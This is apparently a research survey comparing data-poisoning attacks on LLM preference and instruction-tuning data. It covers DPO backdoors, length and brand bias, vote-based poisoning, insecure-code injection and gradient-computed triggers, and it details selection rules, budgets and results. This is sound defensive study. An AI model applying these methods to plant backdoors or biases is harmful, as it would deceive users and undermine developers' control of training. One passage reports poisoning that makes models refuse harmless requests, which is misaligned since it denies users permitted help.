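*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that knowledge of the model helps an attacker. The study used the same Anthropic dataset of 42,537 pairs and the same kind of backdoor, but trained the victim model with DPO instead of a reward model and PPO.

Their informed attacker first trains a private copy of the victim's model on the clean data, then scores each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's implicit DPO reward from the preferred answer's. The score is high when the clean model has firmly learned the pair's label. The attacker poisons the pairs with the highest scores.

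False labels push harder on high-scoring pairs, but this can explain only part of the benefit. The force is 0.5 for a pair with a score of zero and never exceeds 1, so it could hardly do more than double the effect of each label. The content of the pairs probably matters too. High-scoring pairs may contrast a safe answer with a harmful one more clearly, so reversing them may teach harmful behaviour more directly.

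Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the poisoned models on 200 prompts with the trigger attached. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. After five passes over the data, a Llama 2 model averaged 3.42 when 0.5% of its pairs were selected by score and poisoned. Random selection at the same budget gave an average of 2.26, and reaching 3.43 required poisoning 4% of the pairs. About 212 pairs selected by score therefore had nearly the same effect as about 1,700 random ones.

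That eightfold reduction depends on how harm is measured and how long the victim model trains. After two passes, the 212 chosen pairs averaged only 2.09, compared with 2.45 for random poisoning at 4%. The results were also quite noisy, since random poisoning at 5% scored lower after five passes (2.93) than random poisoning at 4%.

The second measure is the difference between the ratings that a reward model trained on clean data gives to answers with and without the trigger. A fuller version of the study, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), gives this measure for three models. The figures below are for five passes over the data, and higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

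| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% chosen | 1% random | 1% chosen | 4% random | 4% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

On this measure, flipping 0.5% of the pairs, chosen by score, was less effective than flipping 4% at random for every model. Flipping 1% chosen by score was nearly as effective as 4% at random for Llama 2 and Gemma, and clearly more effective for Mistral. It therefore seems safer to say that choosing by score cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of four, from about 1,700 to 425, than by a factor of eight. The advantage also depends on how many pairs are flipped. At 0.1% of the data, or about 43 pairs, choosing by score made no consistent difference for Llama 2 or Mistral. At 4%, random selection was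 nearly as effective as choosing by score for Gemma.

More elaborate selection did not improve on the score. Pathmanathan and colleagues calculated the average training gradient over the dataset and chose the pairs whose own gradients pointed most strongly in that direction. This worked better than random selection but worse than the score. It also weakened the backdoor when used as a second filter. On Mistral, using the gradient method to narrow the top 5% of pairs by score down to 1% reduced the backdoor's strength after five passes from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the poisoned pairs evenly over different kinds of prompt did not help either.

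The gradient method here is simpler than the one in Wu and colleagues because it does not estimate how each flip would change the trained weights. A better gradient-based attack might still beat the score-based one. But both methods compared here require the same clean-trained copy of the model, and the gradient method did worse despite using that copy in a more complicated way.

Without a trigger, knowledge of the model gave a much smaller advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that when an attacker flipped labels to make the model harmful in general, flipping 25% of the data chosen by score had the same effect as flipping 50% chosen at random. Even the informed attacker would have to flip more than 10,000 labels in this dataset, which they call impractical. This case matters most for bias, since a slant that every user is meant to see has no trigger. However, a mild slant might need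 fewer false labels, because harmfulness is an extreme goal that safety-trained models strongly resist.

### Why the two backdoor results differ

Rando and Tramèr's oracle and Pathmanathan and colleagues' score select pairs in nearly the same way, by how far apart a model trained on clean data rates the two answers. But the oracle made almost no difference, while the score cut the number of labels an attacker had to flip by more than half.

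Pathmanathan and colleagues treat the contrast as a difference between PPO and DPO, and in the fuller version they suggest that the two stages of PPO-based training may protect it from efficient attacks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Rando and Tramèr found no benefit from careful selection at the first stage, before PPO had begun. The choice of measurement may explain as much. 212 random pairs already did serious damage to the reward model, leaving little for careful selection to add, but they did almost nothing to the DPO-trained models, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Running the oracle's pairs through PPO at a small budget would help settle the question.

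### Planning on the wrong model

Computing the score requires a copy of the victim's model. An outsider attacking a closed model would have to compute it on a surrogate and hope that the same pairs matter in both. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore compared the highest-scoring pairs across their three models. Llama 2 shared almost none of these pairs with the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, the greatest overlap they reported at that budget.

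Two random selections of that size would share about 0.5% of their pairs, so a 22% overlap is far more than chance. But it amounts to only about 47 of 212 pairs, close to the number of flips at which choosing by score made no consistent difference. The remaining pairs might still score fairly high on the second model without reaching its top 0.5%, in which case a transferred attack would do better than the overlap suggests. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare only the lists of pairs and do not report training one model on pairs chosen with another. So far, their large reduction in the number of flips needed has been shown only for attackers who know which open model the victim starts from and hold the victim's preference data.

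### Making answers longer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who wants to make the model's answers longer. Commercial services often charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. The attacker also wants the model to stay safe so that nobody notices the change.

Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, chooses the labels to flip in three steps. It first keeps only the pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. It then uses a reward model trained on clean data to keep the pairs with the smallest gap in reward, because flipping a pair with a large gap would do more damage to the model's safety. Finally, it flips the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random from the pairs that passed the first step, so even their uninformed attacker looked at the lengths.

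The experiment used LLaMA-7B, trained by full RLHF with 5% of the labels flipped. Two models that tended to write equally long answers would each write the longer one on about half the prompts.

| Attack | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Average length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63 | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 57.1% | 74 | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 73.1% | 86 | 9.9% |
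| RankPoison without the reward-gap filter | 82.4% | 116 | 16.7% |

RankPoison clearly outperformed random flipping, including on two other models and a second dataset. It did better at every budget from 3% to 20%, but not consistently at 1%. These results were measured after PPO, so the two stages of RLHF do not in general cancel out the benefit of careful selection.

The last row of the table, which leaves out the filter, best shows how much the attacker must know, because only the filter uses a model. Without it, the attack made answers even longer. Anyone with a word counter could apply the remaining rule, which is to flip the comparisons in which a much longer answer lost. In this experiment, the filter helped by keeping the number of harmful answers down, which makes the attack harder to notice.

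The attacker does not need a reward model for the filter either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with BeaverDam-7B, a public model for detecting harmful text, 75.7% of the answers were longer than the clean model's and 8.3% were harmful. The 8.3% figure may slightly overstate the attack's success, because they also used BeaverDam-7B to count the harmful answers.

RankPoison assumes access to the entire preference dataset, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Flipping 5% of its roughly 330,000 labels also means changing about 16,500 of them, spread over whichever pairs the rule selects. An ordinary rater could apply the length rule to the pairs they were given, but would have fewer extreme cases to choose from. The rater's results would fall somewhere between the random and the unfiltered results, but Wang and colleagues did not test where.

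Length is also unusually easy to measure, as is the number of exclamation marks, the other property tested. Flipping 5% of the labels towards answers with more exclamation marks raised the share of responses containing them from 2% to 76%. To find answers that lean towards one political party, the attacker would have to read them or have a language model do so. Either is slower than counting words, but neither requires access to the model under attack.

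### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

RankPoison already needs fewer label flips because it selects which pairs to flip, and Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number further. This did not always weaken the attack, as Llama 2 7B's answers on PKU-SafeRLHF grew 29% longer both before and after the reduction. Kusaka and colleagues calculated which flips to change from the starting model's features, and this worked even though training then changed the model. In tests on synthetic data, the method began to reduce the number of flips only when there were about five times as many preference pairs as features.

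The saving is small compared with the benefit of choosing sensible pairs, which the attacker can do without knowing any features.

Yang and colleagues tested label flips on log-linear DPO. In the experiment where their greedy search recovered seven planted flips out of 50 comparisons, they also retrained the model on the altered labels. The retrained model's behaviour was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the clean model's behaviour. But the main experiments compare two informed searches, so they do not show how many random flips would have the same effect.

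In their later work on defences, Yang and colleagues did test random flips, as well as flips chosen for their impact on the gradient and flips aimed at a particular target. They flipped 30% of 160,000 labels in each case, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. When they flipped fewer labels, their defences could do more harm than the attack. This suggests that informed flips in realistic numbers may do limited harm to these simplified models, but it may not hold for models in which every layer is trained.

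In the table below, the uninformed attack is a simple rule in the first three rows and random selection in the rows for Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. In the row for Kusaka and colleagues, the comparison is with RankPoison before the reduction.

| Study | Knowledge given to the informed attacker | Budget | Gain over the uninformed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
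| Wu and colleagues, robots | All pairs; the architecture or a similar network | 1–10% of 1,250 pairs | Little up to 5%; gradients ahead at larger budgets |
| Wu and colleagues, Atari | All pairs; a surrogate network | 1–10% | Little for promotion; simple rules usually better for demotion |
| Wu and colleagues, product reviews | All pairs; a surrogate network | 1–10% of 4,500 pairs | None against a neural network, where simple rules did better; slight against a linear model |
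| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | All pairs; a clean-trained reward model | 0.3% of about 30,000 pairs | Not measured; complete success |
| Rando and Tramèr, backdoor | All pairs; a clean-trained reward model | Various shares of about 42,500 pairs | Almost none, measured on the reward model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, backdoor | All pairs; a clean-trained copy of the victim's model | 0.5–1% of 42,537 pairs | About the effect of 4% at random |
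| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | All pairs; a clean-trained copy of the victim's model | 25% | The effect of 50% at random |
| Wang and colleagues, full RankPoison | All pairs; a clean-trained reward model or a public moderation model | 5% of about 330,000 pairs | Longer answers on 73% of prompts instead of 57%, and fewer harmful ones |
| Wang and colleagues, no filter | All pairs; no model | 5% of about 330,000 pairs | Longer answers on 82% of prompts instead of 57%, but more harmful ones |
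| Kusaka and colleagues | All pairs; the starting model's features | Just under 5% at most | 8–30% fewer flips on large datasets; none on a small one |

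## Preference data poisoned by ordinary users and outside contributors

Most of the attackers compared so far could draw on a developer's whole preference dataset, but outsiders usually see only what they contribute. Kusaka and colleagues describe an annotator who can only change labels as arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data. Unlike that annotator, a person with a free chat account can also choose the questions. People who contribute to public datasets can also write both answers in a pair.

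### Voting on the model's own answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. Some providers retrain on such votes, and the paper cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about a sycophantic (excessively flattering) model as a known example of the risk.

This attacker cannot submit their own answers for training, because every answer has to come from the model. Someone who wants the model to describe an invented animal as real must first get it to write that description. Ordering the model to repeat the false claim would produce the text, but upvoting it would teach the model very little, since it already gives that answer to that prompt every time. So the attacker writes prompts that make the true and false answers about equally likely, then votes the false one up and the true one down.

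The implicit reward shows why an even split suits the attacker. KTO, which Hillel and colleagues used for their main experiments, computes this reward from the same ratio as DPO: the new probability of an answer divided by its old one. If the old probability is 100%, the ratio cannot rise above 1. If it is 1%, the ratio could reach 100, but the user would have to ask about 100 times to see the answer once. At 50%, the ratio can still double, and every reply gives the user something to vote for or against.

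The attacker wants to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the votes must also have an effect beyond the odd prompts that produced them. Hillel and colleagues relied on the model to generalise. In the more successful version of their attack, the prompt also contained the ordinary question.

In a separate test of whether models would produce the attacker's false answer, GPT-5 did so 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it. For training, Hillel and colleagues assembled prompts, answers and votes into simulated user logs. They did not use a live service, so the experiment could not test any safeguards a commercial provider may have against unusual prompts or voting patterns.

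### What direct access adds

The main training set had 2,000 items, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues also ran the attack with direct access to the training set, which let the attacker insert the false answer to the ordinary question without getting the model to produce it. Comparing the two attacks shows how much direct access helps the attacker.

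They tested the trained models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that did not. In the open-ended test, it answered a question about the animal in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer reflected the poison.

| Attacker's access | Poisoned items | Picks the false claim | Writes it in an open-ended answer |
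|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 5% | – |
| Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 | 51% | Hardly ever |
| Prompts and votes, with the ordinary question in the prompt | 200 of 2,000 | 65% | Hardly ever |
| Prompts and votes, with the ordinary question in the prompt | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Direct access to the training set | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |

On the multiple-choice test, direct access raised the rate by 92 percentage points, and an ordinary user's votes raised it by 46 to 60, between half and two thirds as much. However, a model that had become unsure whether the animal exists would also pick the false claim about half the time, so the 51% could reflect lost confidence more than a new belief. The 65% is better evidence that the model learned the claim.

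The results were very different on the open-ended test. When Hillel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the models still answered questions about the invented animals much as they had before the attack. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The attacker without privileges thus needed 25 times as many items as one with direct access, for about a sixth of the effect. The open-ended test seems the better measure of harm, because people who use a chatbot mostly read what it writes and seldom make it choose between two prepared statements. By this measure, almost all of the attack's effect depends on direct access.

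The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because Hillel and colleagues trained the models for the open-ended test more gently and for longer to keep them from collapsing. Enough votes may eventually close the gap, as they expect, but an ordinary user of a large service would not supply half of all feedback.

Where the attack worked, routine testing would probably have missed it. Even when the attacker had direct access, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

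### False news and insecure code

A large increase in honest users' feedback only slightly weakened an attack that Hillel and colleagues tested with false financial news, such as a report that a stock index had crashed. When 200 of 2,000 training items were poisoned, the model picked the false report in 81% of multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned items and 10,000 clean ones, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison.

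Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned items all push the model the same way, while the clean ones concern other matters and do not counteract them. This is plausible, and consistent with research on pretraining data in which the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. The experiment shows that unrelated feedback gives little protection, but it did not test honest votes on the same subject. Its clean feedback came from a general-purpose dataset, whereas on a real service some honest users would also ask about the stock market and might vote against a false report.

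The 34% baseline also makes the result harder to interpret. Hillel and colleagues think it makes their estimate conservative, because the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. But one could equally argue that a model with no firm answer is easier to influence. The false reports concerned recent events, about which a model has little knowledge of its own. Like the invented animals, the false news rarely appeared in open-ended answers unless the volume of poison was high.

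Votes were much more effective at making the model write insecure code. The attack favoured a common shortcut that switches off a security check on web connections, leaving them open to interception. With 200 poisoned items out of 2,000, the model used the shortcut in 60% of open-ended coding answers and chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions.

Hillel and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the model had already learned. The insecure shortcut is part of ordinary programming, so the votes only had to make the model use it more often. The invented animal was absent from what the model had learned and conflicted with it. If this is right, votes may be better suited to biasing a model than to teaching it falsehoods. A political slant or a preference for one brand would be closer to the code example, since a model can already write in favour of any party or product.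 Hillel and colleagues did not test either, though, and their evidence for the explanation comes from a single kind of code.

The training method also matters. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, the model picked the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 5% of open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to the KTO results, but the multiple-choice rate is far below KTO's 51% and not much above the 5% baseline. The open-ended results are comparable, since the same number of votes had almost no effect with KTO either.

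### Contributors who write whole pairs

A contributor to a public preference dataset can supply the text they want instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who added complete preference pairs but couldn't control how the developer used them. The attack used no trigger and aimed to make the model mention a particular company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably.

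The attacker needed no knowledge of the victim model. Baumgärtner and colleagues used another language model, Google's PaLM 2, to rewrite good answers from the dataset so that they also mentioned the target in the wanted tone. They marked these as better than ordinary rejected answers, and included other pairs that taught the reward model to tell the wanted tone from the opposite one. They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset of about 349,000 derived from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset of about 44,000.

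Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their attack on FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the preferred answers and trained a separate reward model on the pairs. They then ran three rounds of best-of-N, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest.

Best-of-N can quickly turn a rare behaviour into a common one. Suppose a model mentions a brand in 2% of its answers. If it generates 32 answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one mentions the brand is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. If the reward model always scores such an answer highest, nearly half of the next round's training examples will contain the brand.

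The results often followed this pattern. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the top-ranked answer mentioned the target in the intended tone.

| Target and tone | Dataset | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, favourable | Anthropic | 13.9% | 71.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Shell, unfavourable | Anthropic | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Pfizer, unfavourable | Anthropic | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
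| Coca-Cola, favourable | Reddit | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Attacks that promoted praise succeeded more often (11 of 12) than those that promoted criticism (7 of 12). These figures describe the top-ranked answer, so a user who receives a single unranked answer might see the bias less often, at least in the early rounds.

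Some of the attacks worked too well to be useful, because a model that mentions an oil company in reply to almost every question would soon attract attention. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not test this.

The attack also depends on the developer using the same poisoned source for both fine-tuning and the reward model, a choice the attacker does not make. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the poisoned model's answers, it rarely ranked those with the target highest until most answers contained it. If only the reward model is poisoned, the language model may seldom produce the target for it to reward. In these tests, the attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the target in more than 5.3% of cases, and sometimes when it did so less often.

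Fendley and colleagues contrast the 1% poisoning rate with earlier poisoning of RLHF, which required a possibly impractical amount of data. The percentage makes the newer attack look smaller than it was. One per cent of the Reddit dataset is 3,500 pairs, while the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed was about 2,100. The developer also fine-tuned on one answer per prompt, so the attacker's text made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples. The two attacks had different goals, but the newer one did not clearly require less work from the attacker.

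Adding fewer poisoned pairs mainly reduced the attacker's control over tone. With 1,000 added pairs instead of 2,000 on the Anthropic dataset, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original good one 86% of the time, compared with 88%. But it scored the intended tone above the opposite tone in only 57% of comparisons, down from 92%. A company that only wants the model to mention its name could use fewer pairs than one that also cares what the model says about it.

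### How success grows with the amount of poison

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested similar attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, all trained with DPO. The attacker could alter existing pairs and pay for access to a commercial model, but did not need the victim's weights. In one attack, GPT-4o-mini rewrote preferred answers to mention a brand or a political subject, and a trigger in the prompt activated the behaviour. With 3% of the pairs poisoned (about 4,800 of 160,800), the average increase in such mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

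Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted formula is:

ln(mention rate) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

Here r is the poisoned share of the dataset, so 3% is 0.03. The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Mention rate from the formula |
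|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate by about four. For this model and brand, the formula suggests that the first 1,600 pairs have hardly any visible effect and that most of the damage comes from the last few thousand. An outsider who can place only a hundred pairs would have no noticeable effect. This is almost the reverse of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour.

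The formula is only a rough guide. At 3% it comes close to the measured value for Llama-3-8B, just under 6%, but the formula for Qwen-1.5-14B gives 6.5% when the measured value was 65%. Some models may therefore be affected by small budgets much more strongly than their formulas imply. The exponential growth must also level off before the rate reaches 100%.

Larger models did not reliably resist the attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions increased by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the model with 7 billion weights, 78 for 14 billion and 54 for 32 billion. In Llama 2, however, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion weights to 12 at 13 billion. In a second attack, which used a trigger to make answers worse in some respect such as helpfulness or honesty, the damage grew steadily with size across the Qwen-2.5 models. All these models are small by current standards,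 so the trend for the largest commercial models is unknown.

Success was also hard to predict. With the same trigger and budget, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in about 6% of its answers but Trump in 86%. When only the trigger changed, the Tesla figure ranged from 5% to 97%. An attacker with a copy of the starting model could test several versions of the poison first, while an outsider attacking a closed model has to guess. In experiments like these, knowledge of the model seems to matter more for predicting whether an attack will work than for carrying it out.

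### Why a learned preference may not change what a model writes

Some attackers could offer developers an entire dataset. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned datasets that also raise a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied flipped preference labels.) Most of their experiments trained models to imitate example answers, and in those the backdoors worked in 82% to 100% of cases.

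Their attack on preference data was much less effective. They poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the preferred answer was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity. After DPO, Pythia-2.8B expressed the negative attitude in 30% of its answers to new prompts about AI and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%, up from 1% for both.

Yet the models had learned the preference. Before training, Pythia gave the negative answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. After training, Pythia did so in 98.7% and Qwen in 99.6%. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such large increases.

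One explanation is that DPO only compares the two answers in each pair. Suppose a model initially gives the poisoned answer a probability of 0.1% and the clean one 1%, and training reduces these to 0.08% and 0.01%. The poisoned answer was a tenth as likely as the clean one and is now eight times as likely, so the model has learned the preference in the training data. But it is less likely to write the poisoned answer than before, because the lost probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

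This can happen without any flaw in the training. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO learns how the ratio between two answers' probabilities should change relative to the reference model. The preferred answer need not become more likely than the other, and both can become less likely even when the ratio moves in the right direction. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an extreme example with three possible answers, where a model ranks the best two correctly but nearly always writes the third, which is much worse than either.

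The same thing happens to real models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less probable while the model's fit to the preferences improves. In its experiments, this could be severe even when training used a single prompt and one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the effect on both training and test data, and identifies similarity between the preferred and rejected answers as an important cause. Wu, Hong and colleagues designed the two answers in each poisoned pair to be similar, differing mainly in their attitude to AI, so displacement may have weakened their attack.

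However, they did not show this directly. They measured the preference on pairs from the training set but counted negative answers on new prompts. The models might have memorised which answer was better in each training pair without learning the general attitude. Checking whether the models also favour the negative answer in unseen pairs, and whether its probability rose or fell, would help distinguish memorisation from learning the attitude.

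PoisonBench also suggests that the relative comparison of answers does not fully explain why DPO is a weak route for poison. It tested several alternatives to DPO, including SLiC-HF, which adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. If the comparison were the only reason, this term should have made the attack stronger, but the average damage was slightly lower, at 28 points compared with 30 for DPO. The extra term may have mattered less there because the attack aimed to make answers less helpful or less safe, which does not require any particular text to become likely.

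An answer must also come up in training before a preference can affect it. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an idealised DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. A neural network generalises from one answer to similar ones, but it is hard to predict how far. Best-of-N training avoids much of this difficulty because the model imitates the answers that the reward model ranks highest, which raises their probability directly. This may be why the attacks of Baumgärtner and colleagues had such strong effects on what the model wrote.

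Fu and colleagues provide the closest comparison between poisoning preference pairs and poisoning the examples that a model imitates during fine-tuning. They ran their brand and political attack on both kinds of data. When they poisoned the fine-tuning examples instead of the preference pairs, the average increase in mentions rose from 4 to 86 percentage points for Phi-2, from 43 to 95 for Llama-3-8B, and from 82 to 97 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Phi-2 was the least affected in both cases, but its almost complete resistance to poisoned preferences gave it little protection against poisoned fine-tuning examples.

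## Instruction-tuning data: optimised and plainly written examples compared

In Fu and colleagues' tests, poisoned example answers changed models more than poisoned preference pairs did. They also suit an attacker with little expertise, who can write them directly or have a chatbot do so. Optimising them against a model is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of examples needed or works where plainly written ones fail.

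### Ranking examples with a simple formula

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack meant to make models judge a text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen name. The attacker could add a few hundred examples to the training data. They did not know the victim model's weights, but trained a similar model as a surrogate. The victims were versions of T5, an open model from Google, with 770 million to 11 billion weights.

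Full gradient-based methods would have been too expensive for models of this size. Wan and colleagues took their rule from a much simpler model, which gives every word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a text and converts the sum into a probability p that the text is positive. When this model trains on an example labelled positive, the push on the name's weight is:

push = c × (1 − p)

Here c is the number of times the name appears. A text that mentions the name three times and has a 10% chance of being positive gives a push of 2.7, while one that mentions it once and has a 90% chance gives 0.1. As with false preference labels, training pushes hardest where the model gives the label a low probability.

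To choose the poisoned examples, the attacker computed p with the surrogate model, rescaled c and p to run from 0 to 1 across a collection of texts, and picked the texts with the highest c − p. In the stronger version of the attack, the chosen texts were hostile but labelled "positive".

The training set had about 500 examples from each of ten tasks, so 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of it. A model with 3 billion weights trained on this set misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, across thirteen tasks it had never trained on. When every label had to be truthful, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% with 400.

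A further test isolated the effect of the ranking by comparing it with random selection. With 100 falsely labelled examples, random selection did better than the formula on ordinary sentiment tasks, by 83.8% to 69.2%, but the formula did better on detecting toxic language, by 70.7% to 37.7%. (The paper prints the toxicity figures in the opposite order, but its text describes random selection as the weaker method.) Nine of the thirteen tasks concerned toxicity, so the overall average is about 70% for the formula and 52% for random selection. The formula seems to have helped the poison spread to tasks unlike the ones the attacker had tampered with.

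This is an advantage, but an attacker may not need a model to get it. Anyone can count how often a name appears in a review and tell by reading whether the review is hostile. Wan and colleagues did not test how well the rule works when a person applies it.

Where the attacker could place the examples mattered at least as much. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whose input mentioned the name. They used 756 poisoned examples each time but varied the number of tasks these were spread over. With two tasks, the model's scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With 36 tasks, they fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can contribute to many parts of a dataset can get that improvement without knowing more about the model.

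### Letting a chatbot write the answers

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has no access to the victim model. The paper's method, AutoPoison, has a chatbot answer ordinary requests while following a hidden instruction, such as to mention a certain brand. The attacker then pairs each answer with the original request and leaves out the hidden instruction, so the resulting example looks like a normal answer that mentions the brand.

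Shu and colleagues poisoned 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 training examples, or 1% to 10%. They trained OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and later two Llama models, then counted how often the brand appeared in answers to about 15,000 new requests. Mentions rose with the share of poisoned examples, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. Of the three models with around 7 billion parameters, the newest, Llama 2, was the least affected when the share was 5% or less.

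For comparison, Shu and colleagues also inserted a short phrase with the brand name at random points in existing answers. This had less effect on the trained models. They suggest that models learn easily from chatbot-written answers because language models already assign such text a high probability. Fluent poisoned answers therefore biased the models more than clumsy ones, but neither attacker knew anything about the victim, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that knowledge would help.

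The choice of chatbot seems to matter little. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the poisoned examples, but those written by a much smaller open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, had a comparable effect. An attacker could therefore generate the examples on their own computer, where no commercial provider would see the requests.

A second attack was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests and give plausible reasons. The crude method, which used a fixed refusal message, became less successful as the attacker added more examples containing it. This was largely because only refusals that gave a reason counted as successes, and the fixed message gave none.

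### Computing a trigger from the model's gradients

The best evidence for optimisation comes from *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Their attacker can query the victim model for its losses and gradients. They call this setting "grey-box", though many authors would call it white-box.

The attacker uses the gradients to find a trigger. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary token at the end of a request and estimates which replacements would most increase the probability of the answer the attacker wants. It tests a sample of these on a batch of requests, keeps the best one and repeats. The attacker then adds the finished trigger to 40 training examples, about 1% of the data.

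Qiang and colleagues compared this with several attacks that need no gradients, using 40 poisoned examples each time. The table shows how much accuracy fell, relative to a model trained on clean data, when the trigger was present. In the sentiment task, the attacker wanted the model to judge every film review positive. A model that always did this would lose about half its accuracy, so a drop near 50% means the attack succeeded completely. The other task was to sort users' requests by subject.

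| Model | Task | Fixed, uncomputed trigger | Chatbot-written poison | Computed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment | 47% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | Sorting requests | 58% | 86% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B | Sentiment | 40% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | Sorting requests | 56% | 82% | 81% |
| Flan-T5 3B | Sentiment | −1% | 0% | 48% |
| Flan-T5 3B | Sorting requests | 3% | 1% | 66% |
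| Flan-T5 11B | Sentiment | 0% | −2% | 55% |
| Flan-T5 11B | Sorting requests | 0% | 7% | 76% |

Using gradients helped the attacker little or not at all on the Llama 2 models. The best simple attack did slightly better than the computed trigger in three of the four rows and was 7 points behind in the other. But an attacker would have to guess which simple attack to use, and the chatbot-written poison worked poorly on one task and very well on the other.

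On Flan-T5, the two simple attacks in the table had almost no effect, while the computed trigger worked well. A third simple attack, which rewrites sentences to follow an unusual grammatical pattern, lowered accuracy by 16% to 26%. Flan-T5 had already been through extensive instruction tuning, so 40 ordinary examples may be too few to change its behaviour, but this is only a guess. In the work by Wan and colleagues, 100 plainly chosen examples were enough to change the behaviour of the T5 models they trained.

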